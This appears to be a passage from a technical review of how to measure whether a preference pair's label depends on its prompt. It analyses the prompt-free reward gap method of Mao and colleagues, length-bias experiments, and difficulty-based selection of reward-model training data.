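The prompt-related gap can rank pairs differently from the score in bits. Suppose one pair has a gap of 5 under its own prompt and 2.2 under the other prompts, while a second pair has gaps of 2.2 and 0. The prompt-related gap is 2.8 for the first pair and 2.2 for the second, so the prompt seems to matter slightly more for the first. In probabilities, however, the first pair goes from 0.90 to 0.993 and scores only 0.14 bits, while the second goes from 0.50 to 0.90 and scores 0.85 bits. The score in bits is better for finding pairs that a model cannot fit without the prompt, while the prompt-related gap is better for checking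 whether a particular model's preference changes with the prompt.

A swapped-prompt score can also reflect a weakness in the reward model rather than a property of the data. A reward model that ignores prompts will give the capitals pair the same gap whichever country the user asks about. The pair will then score as prompt-free, even though the model needs to train on pairs like it. Mao and colleagues also warn that treating the reward as a sum of two parts may not suit every reward model.

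The score depends heavily on the replacement prompts. Random ones seldom reverse a preference, as the capitals pair showed. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried random prompts of nearly the same length as the original, and the prompts most similar to it in wording or meaning, which are more likely to reverse the preference. Prompts written to suit each response, like Zhou and Li's, make a reversal even more likely, but they take more work to produce, and someone should check that they favour the intended responses. Paraphrases of the original prompt are a useful control for the effect of wording. With any of these prompts, the change in the gap between the two responses' rewards is a safer score than the change in one response's reward, which includes any points the model gives to every answer on a topic.

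Lu and colleagues reconstruct the prompt from each response. This takes little compute, since they trained their decoder in under an hour on one graphics card. But the method measures relevance, which hardly distinguished chosen responses from rejected ones in their tests.

### Cost and reliability

| Score | Extra training | Work for each pair | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| With and without the prompt | Two models, or ten with five-way splitting | Two predictions | The starting model and the dataset |
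| The same score from a few examples | None | Two longer predictions | The language model and the examples |
| Swapped prompts from the dataset | None | Two scores per replacement prompt | The reward model and the choice of prompts |
| Swapped prompts written to order | None | Writing the prompts, then two scores for each | The reward model and the quality of the prompts |

Swapping avoids extra training, but with four replacement prompts, one pass over 80,000 pairs takes 640,000 extra reward scores. Training two small models could easily take less compute, but their scores may not carry over to the larger model that the developer wants to train. A larger model may use the prompt better, which raises the score, but it may also be better at working out the question from the responses, which lowers it.

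On SNLI, PVI was fairly stable, with scores correlating above 0.80 across models and above 0.85 across random seeds. On CoLA, where the input contains less usable information, the correlations between models were only 0.40 to 0.65. Scores on preference data are also likely to be less stable, since Zhang and colleagues measured 0.969 bits of usable information in SNLI with T5-base, about eight times the figure for the preference dataset SHP. A prompt score also compares two trained models, so it picks up noise from both. Before removing individual pairs, a developer should check that their ranking stays similar when the random seed changes.

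Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*, avoid fine-tuning. They show a language model a few labelled examples, once with the inputs and once without, and compare the probabilities it gives to the correct label. They tested eight models on seven classification datasets. When they changed the examples, the median correlation between the old and new scores was 0.71, but 23% of the correlations were below 0.3. The average score did not differ significantly between sets of examples, but a filter could still select different pairs, because their ranking can change while the average stays the same.

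With preference pairs, this shortcut can also overstate how much the prompt adds. A response-only model trained on thousands of pairs can learn that annotators in this dataset prefer longer answers. A language model given only a handful of examples may not learn this, so without the prompt it may give the labelled winner a lower probability than the trained model would.

### General quality and artifacts get the same score

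None of these methods can distinguish the kettle pair from the Moon pair, because a model can keep the same preference in both when the prompt is missing or different. Mao and colleagues call a large prompt-free gap "strong prejudice". That description fits the Moon pair, but in the kettle pair the gap reflects general quality.

EmoPrefer shows how hard it can be to separate style from quality in real data. Win rates for the systems that wrote the descriptions ranged from 32% to 79%. A system might win often because people like its style, or because it describes emotions more accurately. Yang and colleagues trained a reward model with a penalty that kept its main score from following length or a system's usual win rate, and that score fell to about chance. They note that the penalty may have removed signs of real quality along with style.

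Developers can make some progress by naming a suspect feature and conditioning on it, as Zhang and colleagues did with length. Training one model on length alone, another on the responses, and a third on the responses plus the prompt would divide the usable information into what length provides, what the rest of the responses adds, and what the prompt adds. The second part would still mix coherence and civility with any artifact that nobody had named, and the first could include some real quality, since longer answers are sometimes better. Someone who knows what the annotators were meant to reward has to judge which information reflects quality and which is an artifact.

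## What happens when training favours pairs with a small prompt-free reward gap?

Mao and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) found that reward models score higher on RewardBench when they train mostly on pairs with a small prompt-free gap. The result held for three base models and two collections of pairs. The prompt may have little to do with the improvement, though. Their rule overlaps heavily with the simpler rule of training on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly or with low confidence, which they did not test.

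### Defining the prompt-free gap

Write $\Delta(x)$ for the reward gap between two fixed responses under prompt $x$. The split described earlier then becomes:

$$\Delta(x) = d + e(x)$$

The number $d$ is the prompt-free gap and $e(x)$ is the prompt-related gap. In their conference slides, Mao and colleagues describe the prompt-free gap with a question: "If the prompt is unknown, which response does the reward model prefer?" The split still needs a rule for choosing $d$.

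Mao and colleagues reject the obvious rule, which is to average each response's reward over many prompts and take the difference between the two averages, because a rare extreme reward can dominate an average. In their extreme example, response A scores 1,000,000 and response B scores 0 under one prompt in a thousand. Under every other prompt, A scores 0 and B scores 1. The averages, about 1,000 for A and about 1 for B, strongly favour A, although the model prefers B under 99.9% of prompts.

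Real reward models don't give scores of a million, but less extreme scores can cause the same problem. If A beats B by 10 points on 10% of prompts and loses by 1 point on the rest, A's average lead is 0.1 points, even though B wins on 90% of prompts.

Their solution is to average probabilities instead of rewards. The sigmoid turns every gap into a probability between 0 and 1, so a single prompt with an enormous gap can't outweigh all the others. The prompt-free gap is the number $d$ that satisfies

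$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(x \mid y_c,\, y_r)}\big[\sigma(\Delta(x) - d)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

We take the average over prompts that could have led to these two responses. Once we subtract $d$, the remaining gap favours neither response on average. The prompt-free gap for A over B is about −1 in the extreme example and about −0.8 in the milder one, so both now favour B.

### The argument from mutual information

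Mao and colleagues derive this rule from conditions on mutual information, which measures how many bits you learn about one random quantity by observing another. To apply it, they turn each part of the gap into a weighted coin flip that determines which of the two responses wins.

| Symbol | Probability that the first response wins | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| $\tilde{Z}$ | $\sigma(d)$ | The prompt-free part alone |
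| $Z$ | $\sigma(e(x))$ | The prompt-related part alone |
| $W$ | $\sigma(\Delta(x))$ | The whole reward model, given the prompt |
| $\tilde{W}$ | $\mathbb{E}_x[\sigma(\Delta(x))]$ | The whole reward model, averaged over prompts |

A good split should then solve this problem, where $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty in a coin flip:

$$\max\; H(Z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(\tilde{Z};\tilde{W}) = I(\tilde{Z};W), \qquad I(Z;\tilde{W}) = 0$$

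The equality on the left says that the prompt-free preference carries as much information about the model's average preference as about its preference under the actual prompt. Using the actual prompt adds no shared information, as we would expect for a preference that doesn't depend on the prompt. The condition on the right requires the prompt-related preference to carry no information about the average preference. Maximising $H(Z)$ makes the prompt-related part favour each side equally often across the dataset, so any overall lean towards one side comes from the prompt-free part.

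Two theorems connect this problem to the rule. By Theorem 1, the equality on the left holds whenever $d$ is the same for every prompt. The proof is a calculation of the joint probabilities of the coin flips. Because $\tilde{Z}$ doesn't depend on the prompt, averaging the model's preference over prompts before or after combining it with $\tilde{Z}$ gives the same result.

By Theorem 2, if the rewards are bounded, every pair has a $d$ that brings the average to one half, and the resulting split solves the whole problem. To see why such a $d$ exists, suppose we set it at or below the smallest possible gap. Every remaining gap is zero or positive, so the average probability is at least one half. If we set $d$ at or above the largest possible gap, the average is at most one half. Raising $d$ lowers the average steadily, so the average equals one half at exactly one value of $d$.

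The theorems show that the rule is one solution, but not that it is the only one. The conditions and the entropy all concern the dataset as a whole, so a split whose prompt-related part leans one way on some pairs and the other way on others could also satisfy them, as long as the leans cancel out. Requiring balance on every pair is a sensible definition, but it is stricter and doesn't follow from the mutual-information conditions alone.

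### Two worked pairs

The crossing has no simple formula, but a binary search finds it quickly. Suppose each of two pairs has a gap of 3.0 under its own prompt, and we recompute both gaps under two other prompts. The original prompt gets a weight of 0.5, and the other two get 0.25 each.

In the agreement pair, the other prompts give gaps of 2.0 and 2.5, so the model prefers the same response throughout. In the reversal pair, they give −3 and −2, so the preference flips. For the reversal pair, we need the $d$ that solves

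$$0.5\,\sigma(3-d) + 0.25\,\sigma(-3-d) + 0.25\,\sigma(-2-d) = 0.5$$

The answer must lie between the smallest and largest gaps, −3 and 3. Each step of the search tests the midpoint, checks whether the average is too high or too low, and discards half of the remaining range.

| Trial $d$ | Weighted average | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.518 | Raise $d$ |
| 1.5 | 0.419 | Lower $d$ |
| 0.75 | 0.473 | Lower $d$ |
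| 0.375 | 0.496 | Lower $d$ |
| 0.188 | 0.507 | Raise $d$ |
| 0.281 | 0.501 | Raise $d$ |

The search finds a prompt-free gap of about 0.3 for the reversal pair and about 2.6 for the agreement pair. Under the original prompt, the prompt-related gap is therefore about 2.7 for the reversal pair and only 0.4 for the agreement pair, although their total gaps are equal.

The search adds almost nothing to the cost of scoring the responses under the replacement prompts, since every step reuses the same three gaps.

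Mao and colleagues treat the prompt-free gap as depending on both the reward model and the data. The same two responses could therefore have different prompt-free gaps in a collection of coding questions and a collection of travel questions.

### How much weight the original prompt gets

In principle, the weights come from Bayes' rule. If $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a language model writes response $y$ to prompt $x$, and it writes the two responses independently, then

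$$P(x \mid y_c, y_r) \propto P(x)\,\pi(y_c \mid x)\,\pi(y_r \mid x)$$

When the prompts are drawn at random from the dataset, $P(x)$ is the same for all of them, so each prompt's weight is proportional to the product of the other two factors. Irrelevant prompts, such as a question about kettles when the answers are "Canberra" and "Wellington", therefore get almost no weight.

The generation probabilities are often unknown. For example, Reddit users wrote the responses in SHP, and many public collections mix the output of several models. When the probabilities are unknown, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight $p$ and the other prompts the remaining $1-p$.

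The choice of $p$ matters a lot. This table shows the prompt-free gaps of the two worked pairs for different values of $p$, with the remaining weight split equally between the other two prompts.

| Weight $p$ on the original prompt | Agreement pair | Reversal pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2.5 | −1.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The score separates the pairs clearly at $p = 0.5$ but barely at $p = 0.9$, and at $p = 1$ the prompt-free gap equals the total gap. For any $p$ above one half, the prompt-related gap under the original prompt can't exceed $-\ln(2p-1)$ in size, however strongly the other prompts reverse the preference. That limit is 0.69 at $p = 0.75$ and 0.22 at $p = 0.9$. Selecting pairs by their prompt-free gap is therefore nearly the same as selecting them by their total gap when $p$ is high.

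Exact weights from Bayes' rule would often have the same effect. Suppose each token of a 200-token response is only 5% less likely under another prompt than under its own. The whole response is then about 30,000 times less likely, and a pair of such responses almost a billion times. The original prompt would get nearly all the weight unless the dataset contained a close variant of it. A moderate fixed $p$ therefore both substitutes for the missing probabilities and stops the score from collapsing into the total gap.

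### Choosing the pairs for each step

The reward model keeps changing during training, so the algorithm recomputes the prompt-free gaps as it goes. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of pairs and find each pair's prompt-free gap with the current reward model.
2. Split the batch into a low group and a high group by clustering the gaps, and note the boundary between the groups.
3. Move a running threshold slightly towards that boundary.
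4. Train on the pairs whose gaps are below the threshold.
5. Put the other pairs back, so that they can come up again later.

In a batch with prompt-free gaps of −0.8, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 2.4 and 2.6, clustering puts the boundary at about 1.3. If the old threshold was 0.8, and the new one is a weighted average of nine tenths the old threshold and one tenth the boundary, the threshold moves to 0.85. Training then uses the four pairs with the lowest gaps and sets aside the other two.

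The threshold has to change during training because the scale of the gaps changes considerably, even in a one-billion-parameter model. Mao and colleagues use a running average because a threshold computed from a single batch is too noisy.

A gap counts as large only relative to the other gaps in its batch. Clustering always produces two groups, even at the start of training, when the largest gap in a batch may be only 0.3, so the algorithm can skip pairs that the model has hardly begun to learn.

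A skipped pair may contribute the next time it comes up. The algorithm limits how often each pair can return, so that it doesn't cycle endlessly through pairs with large gaps. A pair whose gap stays large throughout training may contribute little or nothing, in which case prioritising has much the same effect on it as filtering.

Mao and colleagues tried two clustering methods, Otsu's method and K-means, each with a running-average weight of 0.8 and of 0.9. With Llama-3-8B trained on SHP, the four combinations averaged between 0.70 and 0.72 on RewardBench. It is unsurprising that the clustering methods gave similar results, since both minimise the spread within the two groups. The comparison did not test a quite different cut, such as always skipping the top tenth of the batch. They then used the best-performing settings, but choosing those settings could account for only about 2 points of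 the gains reported below.

### Why skipping might help

The rule favours pairs whose prompt-free gap is low or negative. Training on such a pair raises its total gap by increasing the prompt-related gap, the prompt-free gap or both, and Mao and colleagues consider either increase useful. A larger prompt-related gap means the model has learned more about the prompt. A rise in a negative prompt-free gap means the model has unlearned a preference that was based on the responses alone and contradicted the label.

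Pairs with a large prompt-free gap are less useful for training. If their prompt-related gap is also large, the total gap is so large that the gradient is close to zero. If the prompt-related gap is small, the preference comes mainly from something like length, and more training would strengthen the model's reliance on it.

This second argument is weaker late in training, when the gradient multiplier from the Bradley-Terry loss is so small for pairs with large gaps that ordinary training barely updates on them. Skipping these pairs matters more early on, when a relatively large gap might be 0.5 and the multiplier is still 0.38. The algorithm may work mainly by preventing the model from learning the easiest response-only cues first and by spending more of its updates on other pairs.

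The rule also doesn't match its stated aim. Mao and colleagues want prompt-free gaps with small absolute values, because they regard a strongly negative gap as a prejudice too. But the algorithm ranks pairs by the signed gap, so a pair with a gap of −3 is among the first it trains on, well before a pair with a gap of 3.

Their justification is that training pushes the −3 towards zero, which is sound when the label is right. But if someone mislabelled the kettle pair by marking the abusive gibberish as the better answer, a sensible reward model would give the pair a strongly negative prompt-free gap, and the algorithm would keep selecting it. A rule based on absolute values would set the pair aside, whereas the signed rule concentrates training on wrong labels that contradict general quality. Using the label to select pairs also introduces a bias.

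If the kettle pair is labelled correctly, this approach handles it better than a permanent filter would. The model trains on the pair until its gap rises above the threshold, and by then has learned at least something about rejecting abuse. If later training weakens that preference, the gap falls and the pair becomes eligible again, if it has any returns left.

### A planted length bias

To test the algorithm on a known artifact, Mao and colleagues built a length-biased dataset from SHP. They took every pair in which the chosen response was longer and added a quarter as many pairs in which it was shorter, so the longer response was the chosen one in 80% of pairs. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on this dataset with and without the algorithm.

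Under ordinary training, the prompt-free gap rose quickly for pairs with a longer chosen response and fell for pairs with a shorter one, so the model was learning to reward length. The prompt-related gap also grew, but more slowly. With the algorithm, the prompt-free gap stayed near zero for both kinds of pair while the prompt-related gap grew.

The table shows RewardBench accuracy in percent, averaged over three random seeds. It includes a second experiment in which some prompts have an added instruction about length.

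| Training pairs | Method | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-biased | Ordinary | 78.0 | 29.8 | 36.4 | 58.2 | 50.6 |
| Length-biased | Prioritised | 86.8 | 31.1 | 45.1 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| Original plus length instructions | Ordinary | 80.7 | 28.5 | 40.2 | 36.5 | 46.4 |
| Original plus length instructions | Prioritised | 84.3 | 30.9 | 43.2 | 46.7 | 51.6 |
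| Original only | Ordinary | 84.9 | 31.3 | 42.8 | 49.0 | 52.0 |

On the length-biased pairs, the average rose from 50.6% to 55.8%. The standard deviations across seeds were about 1 point, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. But both reward models are weak, since guessing scores about 50%. Both did much worse than guessing on Chat Hard, a category that includes well-written answers to a subtly different question. Attention to the prompt should help most in that category, but the score there rose by only 1.3 points. Most of the gain came from Chat and Safety.

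The planted bias may also have done less damage than the experiment suggests. In the other experiment, ordinary training on the original SHP pairs scored 52.0%, only 1.4 points higher than ordinary training on the length-biased set. Prioritising beat ordinary training on the length-biased set by 3.8 points, so the algorithm seems to have done more than undo the planted bias, though the comparison is rough because the sets differ in size. SHP may already contain plenty of length bias, or the algorithm may help for reasons unrelated to length.

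This experiment can't separate the effect of the prompt-free gap from that of the total gap. Once a model has learned to reward length, pairs with a shorter chosen response have small gaps of both kinds. Selecting by total gap would therefore also have favoured those pairs and reduced the length bias.

### Instructions that reverse the label

The second experiment used the SHP copies described earlier, in which an added sentence about length reverses the label. Prioritising raised the average from 46.4% to 51.6%, close to the 52.0% that ordinary training reached on the original pairs alone.

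The algorithm recovered nearly all of the accuracy lost to the copies, and the remaining difference of 0.4 points is within the variation between seeds. However, Mao and colleagues attribute the recovery to their method prioritising the original pairs, which are harder to learn. The algorithm is meant to make reward models use the prompt, but it recovered its score partly by postponing the copies, which are the dataset's clearest examples of prompt dependence because the label of each one follows from a sentence in its prompt.

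This happens because an original pair and its copy have prompt-free gaps of opposite sign. They contain the same two responses with opposite labels, so if one has a gap of 2, the other has a gap of roughly −2. Under ordinary training, the model came to favour the responses rejected in the original pairs, which gave the copies high gaps and the originals low ones. A rule that selects low gaps would therefore pick the originals.

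The same mechanism could also teach a model to use the prompt. If the model swings too far towards the original labels, the copies' gaps fall below the threshold and the algorithm trains on them again. A model that ignores the added sentence can't fit both versions, so this alternation should push it to use the sentence. There is some evidence that this happened, since both versions had mostly positive prompt-related gaps and prompt-free gaps near zero after prioritised training.

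RewardBench doesn't measure whether a model follows a length instruction, so the 51.6% average can't show how well the model learned the copies. Accuracy on held-out copies would measure that directly. The balancing effect also depends on the same responses appearing with opposite labels, which rarely happens in ordinary preference data.

### Results on ordinary preference data

For their main experiments, Mao and colleagues drew 300,000 pairs at random from RLHFlow, a public collection of about 700,000. They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and repeated the experiments with SHP. They compared their algorithm with ordinary training and with RRM, which adds pairs that contain mismatched responses. These are the average RewardBench accuracies, as fractions:

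| Training pairs | Base model | Ordinary | RRM | Prioritised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow | Llama-3-8B | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| RLHFlow | Mistral-7B | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| SHP | Llama-3-8B | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| SHP | Mistral-7B | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

Prioritising beat ordinary training by 9 or 10 points and RRM by 5 or 6 in every row. The standard deviations over three seeds were 1 to 4 points, so a single row might be misleading, but the pattern is consistent.

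With Llama-3-8B and the RLHFlow pairs, Safety rose from 0.67 to 0.81, Reasoning from 0.78 to 0.89, Chat Hard from 0.50 to 0.59 and Chat from 0.93 to 0.96. The larger models improved on Chat Hard by much more than the small one did in the length experiment. But RRM reached 0.56 on Chat Hard without using the prompt-free gap, so most of that improvement did not require it.

The size of the gains may partly reflect weak baselines. Lu and colleagues used ordinary training on 70,000 pairs, apparently from the same collection, and their reward model based on Gemma-2-9B scored 83.2% on RewardBench. Mao and colleagues reached slightly less, 82%, with their algorithm and over four times as many pairs. The base models differ, so we can't tell from this comparison which method is better. But a baseline of 72% leaves more room for improvement than one of 83%, so the algorithm might add less to a stronger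 reward model.

### Effects on the policy

A better reward model should also lead to better answers from the policy. To test this, Mao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B reward models on SHP and used them for best-of-N selection and DPO. In best-of-N selection, the reward model picked the best of 4 or 32 answers. For DPO, a policy generated several answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, the reward model picked the best and worst, and the policy trained on those pairs.

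Each cell shows the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate in percent, followed by the uncorrected win rate.

| Use of the reward model | Ordinary | RRM | Prioritised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.5 / 38.8 | 39.5 / 40.9 | 40.6 / 42.3 |
| Best of 4 | 33.2 / 42.5 | 35.3 / 38.4 | 38.5 / 45.0 |
| Best of 32 | 35.8 / 45.1 | 41.1 / 44.9 | 44.7 / 48.3 |

Prioritising came first in every comparison. Its advantage over RRM is doubtful for DPO, where the length-controlled difference was 1.1 points and the standard deviations were 0.6 and 1.2. The advantage is more convincing for best of 32, where the difference was 3.6 points and the standard deviations were below 2.

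With ordinary reward models, the uncorrected win rate was 8 to 9 points above the length-controlled one, so much of the answers' apparent success came from their length. Prioritised training reduced the difference to between 2 and 7 points. This is the best evidence that the algorithm reduces an artifact in ordinary data, where nobody planted a bias. RRM reduced the difference as much or more in two of the three tests, to between 1 and 4 points.

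Mao and colleagues also tested the DPO policies on MT-Bench, which grades answers out of 10. On the opening turn, the policy scored 7.83 with ordinary training, 8.35 with RRM and 8.44 with prioritising. On the follow-up turn, the scores were 6.51, 7.46 and 8.03. Prioritising's lead over RRM is within the noise on the opening turn, but about twice the standard deviation across seeds on the follow-up. Follow-up questions depend on the earlier conversation, so the larger lead there fits a reward model that relies more on context, but it could equally reflect better general quality.

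### Is the prompt-free gap responsible?

These results show that the whole procedure works better than ordinary training on these tests, but not which part of it matters. Mao and colleagues discuss selecting pairs by their total gap and note that other researchers have used similar methods to train language models. They argue that splitting the gap is better because a large total gap can hide a prejudice, but they report no experiment that selects pairs by total gap.

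That control would be easy to run, because it would keep the same batches, clustering, threshold and reinsertion and only replace the prompt-free gap with the total gap. If it performed as well as the original algorithm, the benefit would come from concentrating on pairs the model hasn't learned, and developers could skip the extra scoring with replacement prompts. Repeating the experiment with several values of $p$ would be a second test. If the prompt-free gap matters, performance should decline as $p$ approaches 1 and the two rules converge.

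The benchmarks are also a limitation, since RewardBench and AlpacaEval 2 don't separate attention to the prompt from general quality. If prioritising pairs with a small prompt-free reward gap works as intended, it should help more on the Reasonable Preference Reversal set and RMGAP than on RewardBench.

The main limit that Mao and colleagues acknowledge is the additive split. Any reward can be split into a fixed prompt-free part and a prompt-related part, but the prompt-free part may not mean much. Suppose length adds 3 points to a response's reward when the user wants an essay and nothing when the user wants a single fact. The prompt-free gap then mixes the two cases, and its size depends on how many prompts of each kind the dataset contains. For this reason, Mao and colleagues don't use the prompt-related part on its own as a reward. They argue that an inaccurate split can still usefully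 guide training, since it only decides which pairs come first and every update uses the human label and the full reward.

They explain their advantage over RRM in a similar way. RRM trains on artificial pairs whose prompts and responses don't belong together, which they think can disturb preferences the model should keep. Their algorithm uses mismatched prompts only to measure the reward model and trains only on pairs that people or other judges labelled. This explanation is reasonable, but they didn't test it separately from the other differences between the two methods.

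There seems to be no independent replication. Mao and colleagues had not released their code when the paper appeared, but they named their training framework and main settings. They also said that training a reward model took under 12 hours on eight A100 graphics cards. Later work with similar aims uses other methods. Lu and colleagues build a relevance signal into the loss, and *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) introduces a different information-theoretic method for removing several biases at once.

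## Do difficulty scores pick out the prompt-dependent pairs?

Difficulty scores don't reliably pick out prompt-dependent pairs. They measure how hard it is for a model to predict which response won, and a pair can be hard for reasons unrelated to its prompt. Developers often select training pairs by difficulty, but researchers disagree about whether hard pairs are the best or the worst to train on.

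### The main difficulty scores

The simplest score is the reward gap from an already trained reward model. A large positive gap marks an easy pair, and a gap near zero marks a hard one. A negative gap means the model scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one.

A small gap doesn't always mean the two responses are similar in quality. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, found that the gaps of ordinary reward models cluster around zero and that many are negative. But when they asked GPT-4 how strongly it preferred the chosen response in a sample of HH-RLHF pairs, its answers ranged widely, from "negligibly better" to "distinctly superior". Many of the small gaps therefore come from the reward model's uncertainty.

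A policy trained with DPO provides a similar score without a separate reward model. DPO starts from the policy objective given earlier. The best policy for that objective multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

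where $\pi_\theta$ is the trained policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started as. The last term cancels, as before, leaving the implicit reward gap:

$$\Delta_{\text{DPO}} = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training made the chosen response 50 times more likely and the rejected response 10 times less likely. The implicit gap is 0.1 × (ln 50 + ln 10), or about 0.62. DPO uses this gap in the Bradley-Terry loss in place of the reward model's gap.

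Other scores are computed by tracking a pair through training. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) define a pair's learned step as the point in training after which its implicit gap stays above 0.4. They compute it only for pairs outside the training data. Checking every pair after every update takes a lot of compute, so they also train on a random half of the dataset and measure the loss on each pair in the other half. They repeat this until each pair has three held-out losses from three random splits, then average them. The two scores ranked pairs very similarly, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.93.

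The pointwise usable information (PVI) of the whole input is also a difficulty score. If A and B win equally often, a model with an empty input gives each a probability of one half, so

$$\mathrm{PVI} = 1 + \log_2 \sigma(\Delta)$$

A reward gap of 3 gives a PVI of 0.93 bits, a gap of 0 gives 0 bits, and a gap of −3 gives −3.4 bits. The reward gap, the loss and PVI therefore rank the pairs in the same order when they all come from the same model. In practice, the scores disagree because they come from different models trained on different data.

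All of these scores use the total gap, which mixes the prompt-free and prompt-related parts. The conditional score described earlier is the version of PVI that isolates the prompt. "Prompt difficulty" is a different measure, which *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) calculates as the average reward of several responses sampled for a prompt. That average shows how well a model handles the prompt, but not whether the prompt determines which of two given responses is better.

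### Hard pairs and prompt-dependent pairs

The table shows how a pair can be easy or hard whether or not its label depends on the prompt.

| | The label depends on the prompt | The label does not depend on the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | "Canberra" against "Wellington", for a model that knows its capitals | A clear answer against abusive gibberish, or a long answer against a short one where annotators favour length |
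| Hard | Two answers to a long multiplication, for a small model | Two equally good answers, or gibberish that someone labelled as better |

Gao and colleagues give examples for most of the cells in this table. They ranked the pairs in Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a small curated dataset, by held-out loss for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. In the easiest pairs, the rejected responses are in baby talk, full of "*giggle*" and "*bounce bounce*", so you could reject them without reading the prompt. Around the 60th percentile of difficulty, one prompt asks for the sum of two long numbers with no commentary, and another asks for a translation from Japanese into Filipino. In both cases, you need the prompt to judge the responses.

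The hardest pairs include apparent labelling errors. In one pair, the user asks for punctuation in a short text about a ferry trip. The rejected response just adds it, while the chosen one goes on to describe the scenery at length.

If these examples are typical, keeping the easiest pairs would favour context-independent ones, and keeping the hardest would collect mislabelled ones. But Gao and colleagues print only three pairs per level, too few to show how common each kind is.

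### Removing pairs with negative PVI

Zhang and colleagues filtered preference data by difficulty in 2024. They computed PVI with T5-base, removed the pairs with negative scores, and trained Mistral-7B on the rest with DPO. If they computed PVI for predicting the winner, then by the formula above, this filter removes the pairs whose labels T5-base would get wrong.

They tested the trained policies on unfiltered held-out pairs. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive implicit gap. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

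| Dataset | Pairs used | Number of pairs | Reward accuracy | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | All | 43,000 | 72.74% | 60.42% |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | PVI of zero or above | 35,000 | 73.53% | 64.63% |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | Random selection | 35,000 | 71.40% | 60.72% |
| UltraFeedback | All | 61,000 | 72.35% | 55.05% |
| UltraFeedback | PVI of zero or above | 34,000 | 71.00% | 55.50% |

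On the harmlessness pairs, the filter raised reward accuracy by 0.8 points over the full set and 2.1 points over a random selection of the same size. The comparison with the random selection shows that the benefit came from which pairs the filter removed, not from having fewer of them.

On UltraFeedback, the PVI filter removed nearly half the pairs and lowered reward accuracy by 1.4 points. There was no random selection for comparison, so we can't tell whether PVI is a good way to choose which pairs to keep. Another filter, based on non-English text, removed only 9,000 pairs but lowered reward accuracy slightly more, to 70.70%.

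Zhang and colleagues also divided UltraFeedback by PVI into five groups of about 12,000 pairs and trained on each group separately. Pairs with middle to high PVI gave the best reward accuracy, and those with the lowest PVI gave the worst. The easiest pairs, which have the highest PVI, were not the most useful. These results fit the idea that low-PVI pairs contain many errors and that high-PVI pairs teach little new. But PVI covers the whole input, so the results don't isolate the effect of the prompt.

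### Evidence that hard pairs help

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) keeps the hardest 10% of pairs, which are those with the lowest implicit reward gaps. The gaps are computed with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that other researchers had already trained on preferences. The ranking uses signed gaps, so pairs whose labels contradict the scoring model come first.

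They then used four datasets to train reward models based on the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and tested the models on RewardBench. In the table, "easy 10%" is their version of Gao and colleagues' method, which keeps the easier pairs.

| Dataset | Hard 10% | Easy 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 69.2% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 73.1% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
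| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

The hard pairs beat a random selection by 1.3 to 4.0 points, but they beat the full dataset only on SHP. The comparison with easy pairs is less informative than it looks, because Gao and colleagues recommend keeping about half the data rather than a tenth.

Length explains only part of the gain. The selected pairs were somewhat longer than average, so Qi and colleagues also trained on the longest 10% of the Skywork pairs. That scored 73.0%, about one point above random selection, while training on the hard pairs scored four points above it.

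The category scores are more informative about the role of the prompt. On Chat Hard, where the prompt should matter most, the hard pairs beat random selection by 11.9 points with SHP, 13.6 with Skywork, 4.4 with UltraFeedback and 1.6 with RLHFlow. Some of the hard pairs may teach a model to check the prompt, or they may only weaken its preference for polished answers, which would also help in this category.

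Reasoning scores did not improve in the same way. With the Skywork data, training on the hard pairs gave 61.4% on Reasoning, compared with 63.4% for random pairs and 83.5% for the full set. Judging a solution usually requires knowing the question, so a rule that reliably found prompt-dependent pairs should arguably have done better here.

Qi and colleagues also trained an eight-billion-parameter policy with DPO on each selection. Training on the hard pairs raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 0.9 to 1.3 points over random selection, a small but fairly consistent gain.

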